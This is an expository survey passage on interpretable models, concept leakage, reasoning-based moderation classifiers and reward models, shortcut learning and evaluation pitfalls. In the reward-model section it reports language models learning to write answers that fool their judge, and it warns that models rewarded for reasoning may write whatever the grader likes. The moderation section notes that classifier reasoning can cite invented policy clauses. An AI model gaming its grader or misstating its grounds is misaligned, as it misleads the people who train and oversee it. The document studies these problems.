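A model may have too many terms for anyone to read, even if each term is readable. The readmission model has more than 4,000, so Caruana and colleagues explained individual predictions by sorting the terms by how much each added to the patient's risk. The model predicted a 93% chance of readmission for one patient. The terms that added most were 40 inpatient stays in total and 19 in the past year, followed by other counts of recent stays and large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug.

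This list is informative, but it explains only part of the prediction. The top six terms add about 1.5 to the patient's log-odds. Going from the average rate of 8.9% to 93% requires an increase of almost 5, so more than two thirds of the increase comes from terms that aren't on the list. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms can't fully explain a prediction, and report that fewer than 100 are typically relevant to a patient.

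Rudin's answer to the problem is a model made of alternative conditions. A bank might refuse anyone with a short credit history and at least one bad past trade, or with at least four bad past trades, or with a recent delinquency and a high share of delinquent trades. Even if the model had hundreds of conditions, an applicant who met one could read it and know that it was enough for a refusal. Such a condition is like an anchor that is always right. But the applicant may meet several conditions, and then fixing only the one she was told about won't get her the loan.

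The individual graphs can also be hard to read. Koike (2026) writes in *BAM* that the heat maps common methods produce for pairs of inputs are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or compare with what they know. Koike restricted each pair to one smooth hill-shaped surface. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with pairs.

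### Images and text

None of these models suits a photograph, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Text is a little easier, since words have meanings, but a model that adds up a weight for each word has to give "not" the same weight in "not bad" as in "not good". Including weights for pairs of words would fix this example, but not a sentence whose meaning depends on ten words together.

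For images, Rudin offers a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow, the network might match its head and throat to those of particular sparrows in the training pictures and add up the similarities. These matches are part of the computation. Rudin reports that the network is about as accurate as the original networks. A person can see which parts the network matched, but not necessarily why it scored them as similar.

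In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) proposed a different design that uses concepts people have named. The network computes f(g(x)), where g predicts the concepts from the image x and f predicts the label from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts were ten signs of arthritis that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. For birds, they were 112 attributes such as wing colour.

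The models graded the X-rays for severity from 0 to 3, with a typical error of 0.42 for the concept model and 0.44 for a standard network. On 200 species of birds, the best concept model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the standard network 17.5%. But when each species appeared against a different kind of background than in training, the concept model was wrong 48% of the time and the standard network 63%.

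People can also correct the concepts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that entry and get a new grade. In a simulation, replacing two of the ten predictions with the true values reduced the typical error to about 0.3.

### Leakage

Such a model usually represents each concept as a score, which can carry information about more than that concept. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an example in which a model has to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "4" and "5". The data contains no 4s or 5s, so these concepts should be useless. But the first part of the network can give odd digits a score of 0.01 for "4" and even digits a score of 0.02, and the second part can learn to use the difference to tell them apart. Researchers call this leakage, and it is easy to miss because it raises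 accuracy and the concept predictions still look right.

One way to check for leakage is to round every score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) did this with concepts chosen to be unrelated to the label. Accuracy was high with the unrounded scores but fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, with the rounded ones.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, explain why this could be dangerous. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode information about spread in the aggressiveness score. A doctor who corrects that score will erase this information, and the recommendation may change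 for no medical reason.

Developers can prevent this by training the two parts separately and passing on only yes or no. Training then doesn't reward the first part for encoding the label. However, this can reduce accuracy. In Koh and colleagues' test on birds, separate training raised the error rate from 19.9% to 24.0%, though some of the advantage of joint training may have come from leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some designs lose a great deal of accuracy when they can use only the concepts. A low leakage score also doesn't always mean that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero because it predicted the label directly from the image without using them.

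Part of the difficulty is that people choose the concepts in advance, and their list may lack something the task requires. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, a project at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, take the concepts from a black box that has already learned the task:

1. Train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the black box's internal description of each image as a list in which only a few entries are active.
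2. For each entry, show a language model (GPT-4.1) ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and have it name what the first ten have in common.
3. Have the language model mark whether the named concept is present in each of up to 1,000 images.
4. Train a new layer to predict these marks, and a linear classifier to predict the label from them.

The researchers kept explanations short by adjusting the classifier until, on average, five concepts made up at least 95% of the contributions to a class. They held earlier concept models to the same limit:

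| Accuracy | Black box | New method | Best earlier concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

In one case, the model misdiagnosed a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it had wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero gave the correct diagnosis. A doctor could make the same correction but couldn't find out why the network had detected the nests, because the step from image to concept is still a black box.

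Leakage also remains. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, their models were still far more accurate than chance. An earlier method did almost as well as the black box on birds with only one or two random words per prediction. It had marked each word as present only in pictures of the species assigned to it, so the word was a code for the species. In MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (March 2026), De Santis acknowledges that black-box models "still outperform ours".

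### What readable models cost in accuracy

*TabArena* (2025) ranks methods for tabular data on 51 datasets, using Elo ratings, which depend on how often one method beats another. The leading additive model, the explainable boosting machine, had a rating of 1292 after tuning and averaging over several versions. LightGBM, a widely used black box made of boosted trees, had 1532, and the best neural network had 1569. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point gap corresponds to ten wins for every loss, so LightGBM, with a lead of 240 points, would beat the explainable boosting machine about 80% of the time.

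A method can win often by small amounts, so *TabArena* also measures how much lower the best method's error is on each dataset. On average, it was 14.4% lower than the additive model's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. For a model with an AUC of 0.858, like the one for pneumonia, a 14.4% reduction in error would raise the AUC to about 0.878. Whether that improvement justifies giving up a readable model depends on the consequences of the extra mistakes.

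The gap has probably grown since. The 2026 version of the ranking in *TabAbax* (2026) covers 99 methods. Its leaders include Kumo-Tabular, a network pretrained on many tables and then applied to new ones, which won 94.6% of its comparisons. Researchers are trying to make such networks readable too. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces the curves of an additive model.

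Other results are more favourable to additive models. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a new additive model on 300 datasets, and it ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods. In 40 further tests, they removed a region of cases from the training data and tested on that region, where the additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. However, their model includes every pair of inputs. With the 46 inputs of the pneumonia data, that would mean 1,035 heat maps, where Caruana and colleagues used ten. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore come from including too many pairs for people to read.

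Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models do worse when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs. Credit scoring seems to be an easier case for them. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable models did as well as the black boxes.

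The accuracy lost by using a readable model varies so much that a bank can't know it without trying one. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and measuring what each step up in complexity gains. Rudin goes further and proposes two possible legal requirements. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. She admits that, if applied too broadly, this could discourage companies from working on useful systems, since it is hard to sell a model simple enough for anyone to copy. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The refused applicant could then at least find out how much accuracy the bank would lose by using a model whose reasons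 she could read.

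## The view that the system should reason in words before it decides

Readable models are poorly suited to text, such as the posts on a gaming forum. A newer view is that a language model should moderate these posts. The model takes the forum's written policy and the post as input, and writes out how the policy applies before it gives a verdict. A bank could do the same with its lending policy and an applicant's file, and a refused applicant could read which clause counted against her.

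Supporters hope that reasoning in words first will lead to better decisions and produce a text that people can check. A model might provide one benefit without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

The best-known example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes, roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Anyone can download and run it. It takes two inputs, a policy and the content to classify.

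The gaming forum bans advice on cheating but allows complaints about cheaters. Suppose a user complains that half the players in every match use an aiming program. The model might write that the post mentions a cheating tool but doesn't explain how to get or use it, conclude that the exception for complaints applies, and answer "allowed". If the moderators later decide to ban any mention of such tools, they edit the policy, and the model applies the new text to the next post. A classifier trained on labels would need new labels and retraining.

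OpenAI recommends this approach for harms that are new or changing, for subjects too nuanced for small classifiers, and for developers who lack labelled examples or care more about explained labels than about speed.

OpenAI first developed the method for its own use, in a tool called Safety Reasoner. It gave a language model policies and content to label, and rewarded the model when its label matched the one human experts gave. OpenAI says this taught the model to reason about how the policy leads to the verdict. But the reward depended on the verdict, and the company did not directly reward or penalise the reasoning text of gpt-oss-safeguard. Such training favours any reasoning that tends to end in the right answer, whether or not an expert would accept the argument.

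OpenAI also says that developers can review the reasoning to understand how the model reaches its decisions. A moderator who disagrees with a verdict can look for the point where the reasoning gets the post wrong, or notice that a clause is ambiguous and rewrite it. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that is not in the policy the model received. A user's post could therefore be removed under a clause that does not exist. Moderators can catch this by searching the policy for the clause, but it is much harder to find out whether a correctly quoted clause produced the verdict.

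### OpenAI's test results

The company's internal test gives the model a text and several policies at once, and the model gets credit only if its answers match the reference labels for all the policies. With five policies, for example, a model that was right about each one 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right for only about 47% of texts.

OpenAI also used two public collections: a moderation dataset that it had released in 2022, and ToxicChat, which consists of messages that people sent to an open-source chatbot. For these it reports F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really break the policy) with recall (the share of violations that the model flags):

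F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | All policies right | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The last row shows the model that OpenAI trained further to make the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, so the extra training raised its score on the internal test by almost 14 points. OpenAI was surprised that such small models beat gpt-5-thinking, its general-purpose reasoning model at the time, though they did slightly worse on ToxicChat.

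All the models in the table can reason before they answer, so the table doesn't show whether reasoning helps. It also leaves out the obvious comparison, classifiers trained on labeled data, which OpenAI admits can still do better.

### Whether reasoning improves the verdict

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) tested whether reasoning improves verdicts by training two versions of the same language model, which has 1.24 billion parameters, on 127,465 examples of harmful and harmless conversations. One version learned to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. On public tests, the reasoning version had an average F1 score of 81.35%, compared with 81.42% for the verdict-only version. An even smaller classifier that generates no text scored 82.90%, using about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning model.

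These models were small, and their task was mostly to tell harmful text from harmless text. Na found that a single weighted sum of the classifier's internal values could already do this quite well. He expects reasoning to help more when a policy has several steps or rules that combine. He also grants that a written rationale can be worth producing when somebody has to audit the decision, even if it doesn't change the verdict.

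*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compared a label-only classifier with gpt-oss-safeguard. The classifier scores a message for 14 kinds of harm in one pass. It never receives the policy, but it learned from 60,361 labelled records and another 106,978 that a larger model had scored. On users' requests, its F1 was 88.8%. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which received the policy in writing, scored 76.5% and 74.7% and used about three times as much computation. The company that made the classifier, Reflection, also built this test. On public tests, after the researchers removed items whose labels conflicted with the policy, the gap was smaller: the classifier scored 94.1%, and the gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 88.6% and 86.2%.

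One general-purpose reasoning model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, came within 0.3 points of the classifier on Reflection's own requests, using only the written policy. But when each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, the classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek's model caught 46.6%. The researchers used the probability a reasoning model gave to its verdict as its score. These probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, probably because the model has already written an argument for one side by then. With such a model, a platform therefore can't raise the threshold a little to reduce false alarms without missing many real violations.

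### Following a long policy

Reasoning has more to offer when the policy is complicated. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested models on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. In the easiest policies, every rule stands alone. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that stops applying when the user faces a deadline. The hardest policies have a similar structure but use invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. The model had to name every rule that the conversation broke, and no others:

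| Exactly right | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

A model can fail this test and still correctly judge a conversation unsafe, because that requires finding only one violation. The failures matter more for the explanation. If a user broke only rule 3 but is told she broke rules 3 and 9, the decision is correct but the explanation is partly false. Some of the failures may be errors in the answer key, since language models wrote and labelled the cases and human experts checked only a sample.

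Taking one rule at a time helped gpt-oss-safeguard a great deal, but the researchers had already picked out the parts of the policy relevant to each rule. This method also requires running the model about 30 times per conversation for the harder policies. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 as Na would expect. On a looser score that gives credit for near matches, its highest effort setting beat its lowest by 14.5 points for invented concepts and 5.5 for exceptions and conditions, but made little difference when the rules were separate.

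Real policies are long too. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the policy of Bluesky, a social network, and 26,000 in Meta's. They labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and gave several models the policy in varying detail. With the detailed rules, the models flagged roughly half as many posts as they did with only the labels' names and definitions, and they agreed more closely with the human labels. On 1,000 random posts, the best model had an F1 of 0.60 and Bluesky's own moderation system 0.22. Bluesky's system wrongly flagged no posts but caught only 12% of the violations. These figures are rough because only about 27 of the random posts were violations.

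The same model did almost as well (0.59) when given past decisions as examples instead of the written rules, but it cost about three times as much. Majumdar and colleagues also asked two of the models to quote the parts of the policy that supported their verdicts. Each cited about half of the 177 rules. Their citations were mostly similar when they agreed on a label but diverged when they disagreed. For instance, on posts that one model called rude and the other called safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions to it. Policy writers can use these differences to find clauses that need clarifying.

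*LPG* (2026) describes a model that writes down what the user is really trying to do before it considers the policy, so that role-play or indirect wording is less likely to mislead it. If its verdict is "unsafe", it must cite the number of each policy item violated.

### Two stages

Reasoning in words takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate every word. In the tests by Ovalle and colleagues, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard wrote an average of 1,758 tokens (words or parts of words) per item at its highest setting. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches, and says the method is hard to apply to all the content on a platform.

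For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company puts a small, fast classifier in front of Safety Reasoner. Developers tune this classifier for high recall, and Safety Reasoner examines only what the classifier selects. In some other settings, the reasoner works in the background, so the user gets an answer without delay and the company can still step in if the reasoner finds a problem.

Suppose a platform receives a million messages, of which 1,000 break its policy. The fast classifier sends the reasoner 95% of the violations and 2% of the harmless messages, 20,930 in total, so the reasoner has to read only about one message in fifty. But the platform lets the other 979,070 through, including 50 violations, on the basis of a score that nobody can explain. A better reasoner wouldn't catch any of those 50, because it would never see them. Someone harassed in one of them can learn only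 that its score was too low, and doesn't get the kind of argument that the reasoner gives someone whose post it removes.

*SingGuard* (2026) combines both stages in one model. In its hybrid mode, the model first answers only "safe" or "unsafe" and stops there if it is confident. In its slow mode, it goes through the policy rule by rule, for cases where people need evidence or an audit record. The hybrid mode saves time, but if the first answer is confident and wrong, the model skips the reasoning step.

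### Reward models that write before they score

The same debate has arisen over reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce better ones. A traditional reward model takes in a question and an answer and outputs a single number, so it is as opaque as a classifier that outputs only a label. Newer ones write an assessment first, then give a score or pick the better of two answers.

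*RM-R1* (2025) is an early example. On RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models notice subtle errors, its largest model chose the better answer 83.9% of the time, while a scalar model (one that outputs only a number) scored 70.1%. The difference has since shrunk. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports a score of 82.6% for a newer scalar model with only 8 billion parameters.

Such tests may understate what reasoning adds. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, some with reasoning and some without. Both kinds agreed with the larger model to a similar degree. The researchers then used the judges to train other language models. Models trained with judges that didn't reason earned ever higher scores from their judge but ever lower scores from gpt-oss-120b.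 Models trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from both.

Much of that success came from the trained models learning to write answers that fooled gpt-oss-120b, which itself reasons before it scores. The same answers fooled the judge in a popular benchmark. Running the reasoning judges also took as many processors as training the models.

A judge can also choose the better answer for poor reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the human experts' reasons also appeared in a model's assessment. In one case, the experts preferred a set of advertisements partly because it named the product and kept to the length limit. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same set for its emojis and clear labels and matched none of the experts' four reasons, while the larger o3 matched three.

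When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct verdicts, the share of human reasons it matched fell from 25% to 21%. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the reasons as well raised the share of human reasons matched to 37% and also improved the verdicts. This is a warning for policy-reading classifiers, since OpenAI also rewarded only the verdicts. Its argument was that developers should consider how their choices affect people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning. A model rewarded for good reasoning may learn to write whatever the grader likes.

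Other developers grade the reasoning. *AdaGuard* (2026) uses a second model to score a moderation model's account of the message, the policy and whether the message violates the policy. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) grades a reward model's assessment without using human reasons. It breaks the assessment into separate claims and checks whether the evidence supports each claim, whether the claims cover the important differences between the answers, and whether the verdict follows. Training on these checks raised one model's accuracy on JudgeBench, a difficult set of comparisons, from 48.3% to 52.0%, counting only cases it got right with the answers in both orders.

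## What a held-out test can miss

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position.

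At least three rules would have passed the first test. A classifier could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Adding more held-out pictures of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these rules, because all three would classify them all correctly. A tester needs pictures built differently. Shapes in new positions expose the rule based on position, and shapes of random size expose the one based on pixel count.

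The general point takes one line of mathematics. Let f and g be two classifiers, and let P be the distribution that supplies the test cases. Their error rates can differ only because of cases on which they disagree, so

|R_P(f) − R_P(g)| ≤ P( f(x) ≠ g(x) )

Suppose two classifiers, f and g, agree on 99.9% of cases from P, the distribution the test cases are drawn from. Their error rates on P then differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a test on cases from P can show a larger difference only by chance. In use, the cases may come from another distribution, on which f is always right and g is always wrong. The statistical bounds on test error hold for both classifiers, so they don't help anyone choose between them.

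Position is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not where people intend to use the classifier. Geirhos and colleagues stress that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Someone who wanted to sort pictures by layout would call position the right answer and shape the shortcut, and the training pictures fit both rules equally well. Collecting more data often doesn't remove a shortcut. For example, most cows in a larger collection of photographs still stand on grass.

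### Same training, different classifier

Whether a classifier learns a shortcut may depend on chance. Training usually starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues retrained classifiers with the same data and design but different seeds. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check for a particular behaviour.

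These are the results for 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network:

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs but varied much more on some of the altered ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was also a poor guide to its accuracy on altered ones. Larger networks trained on far more photographs showed the same pattern. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with very low contrast.

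Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of ordinary photographs and to about half of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. If a bank's classifier behaved like this, an applicant's result could depend on the random seed used to train it.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out cases. They found this problem in two medical systems designed for real use. One was a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease, of which they trained ten copies. The copies' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on photographs from familiar types, and the smaller number of photographs from the new type did not easily explain the difference. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types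 but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

The second system, which also had ten copies, classified skin conditions. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, so some copies would have looked less fair than others. This evidence is weaker, because the variation seemed too large to be sampling noise for only one skin type (798 test cases, p = 0.03), and the researchers call the result exploratory.

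D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a model that rates how similar two sentences are. All the versions did about equally well on this task, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ones. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender much more than others.

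Underspecification differs from failures in which the wrong feature helps predict the labels in the data. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a classifier would have to use the ink to get the best possible held-out score. Retraining with another seed would not fix this. In an underspecified case, one of the equally accurate models trained with different seeds may be sound, and a suitable stress test could find it.

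Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, propose a measure of how underspecified a task is. Of all the models that a network design allows, they measure the share that could fit both the training and the held-out data and still give different answers on other data. To look for such models, they trained several at once and penalised them for responding to the same features. In one example, three models gave the same answers to most questions about pictures but relied on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, held-out accuracy can't identify the model that will work best under other conditions.

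### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a shortcut in chest X-rays. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on images from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana.

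At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A network that can identify the hospital can therefore do well by giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher score. AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In about three quarters of the pairs in the combined test set, the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the other was from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where identifying the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

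A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two places. One clue was the metal marker that staff put on patients to distinguish left from right. Covering the markers would not have removed every clue. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of about 36 regions, on average.

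To test whether the different pneumonia rates were to blame, Zech and colleagues made up five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate at 5% and varied how it was split:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
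| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network with the lowest held-out score did best in Indiana, and choosing among the five by held-out score would have meant picking the one that did worst there. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the figures are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain without the shortcut.

A hospital can't avoid the problem just by training on its own patients. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department, and a network identified without error which of the two an X-ray came from. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

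### COVID-19 and later cases

Early in the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this design with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

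The researchers considered other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same problem. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive X-rays might have shown no sign of the disease, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only those on which a radiologist had seen signs. They then swapped the left-right markers between positive and negative images. A marker in the style of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

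DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish data, where positive and negative images came from the same region. These networks also did well on held-out images but poorly on the first dataset. Collecting both classes from similar places was evidently not enough to prevent this. Careful curation may help more. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks built to detect particular shortcuts, and found differences in sharpness and contrast between the classes of COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had assembled. It found neither difference in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

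In *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, Alutaibi and Alazmi (2026) combined 11,223 retinal photographs from three public collections, and their best network identified the condition with 95.5% accuracy. When they then audited the data, they found that the width of the image file alone predicted, with 99.98% accuracy, whether a photograph was labelled "diabetic retinopathy". All five of their networks had found every case of that disease in the test set. Alutaibi and Alazmi rebuilt their data from a single collection and withdrew their conclusion that a small network was better than a large one.

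Developers can often correct a shortcut once they know about it. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared remedies on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. They selected training data in which almost all the patients with fluid were of one sex and almost all those without it were of the other. They then tested the networks on the dataset's standard test images and on a selection in which the relation was reversed:

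| Method | AUC, standard test | AUC, relation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Show the rare combinations more often | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Penalise the network if its description of the image reveals the patient's sex | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Separate the information about sex and diagnosis, and show rare combinations more often | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Without a remedy, the network did slightly worse than guessing when the relation was reversed. The simplest remedy, showing the network the rare combinations more often, did almost as well as the best one. But all of these remedies use a record of each training patient's sex, so they can't remove a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

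### Patients whom the average hides

A classifier can also do well on average and badly for a particular kind of patient. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled the test images for drains and found an AUC of 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

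Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors were already treating. The network did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The drain is also a shortcut that an outside test could easily miss, since other hospitals use drains too. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier like this may work equally well everywhere and still be of little clinical use.

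The same team examined a hip fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. The detector found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which another reader is also more likely to overlook. Just 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so they hardly affected the average.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such groups:

1. Before testing, experts list every kind of case that matters and label the test images accordingly. This misses any kind that the experts leave out, and the labelling takes a great deal of work.
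2. After testing, an expert looks through the mistakes for a pattern. This is how the radiologist noticed the drains, but someone has to recognise the pattern, and a rare group may produce too few mistakes to form one.
3. A program sorts the test images into clusters by the network's internal description of them, and people examine clusters with many errors. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones, the clusters did not separate the groups that the team already knew about.

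Testers usually compare groups by age, sex and scanner because hospitals often have records of these. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* notes that testing by group requires such records. Yet *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures don't always follow the categories that developers have on file. Clustering may also miss the cause of an error, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), because training encourages a network to leave irrelevant differences between images out of the internal description that the clustering program sorts.

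Drains are still relevant to newer models. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (August 2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues studied a model that had learned from X-rays and written reports together. They left its image network unchanged and trained small classifiers on the output of 17 successive stages. The last classifier detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without, a much smaller gap than in the older network. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the classifiers for the later stages were more confident about images with a drain. This is consistent with the classifiers using drains as a shortcut, but doesn't prove that they did.

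The drain labels were also unreliable. A program had supplied them for the patients without a collapsed lung, and when the researchers inspected five images, three it had marked "no drain" contained one. Errors like these can hide a real gap between groups. Pedersen and colleagues also found that the final classifiers were overconfident despite their good AUCs. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are too high.

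### Labels that stand in for something else

A held-out test can't show that the labels measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, gives the standard example. US health systems were using a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

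Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

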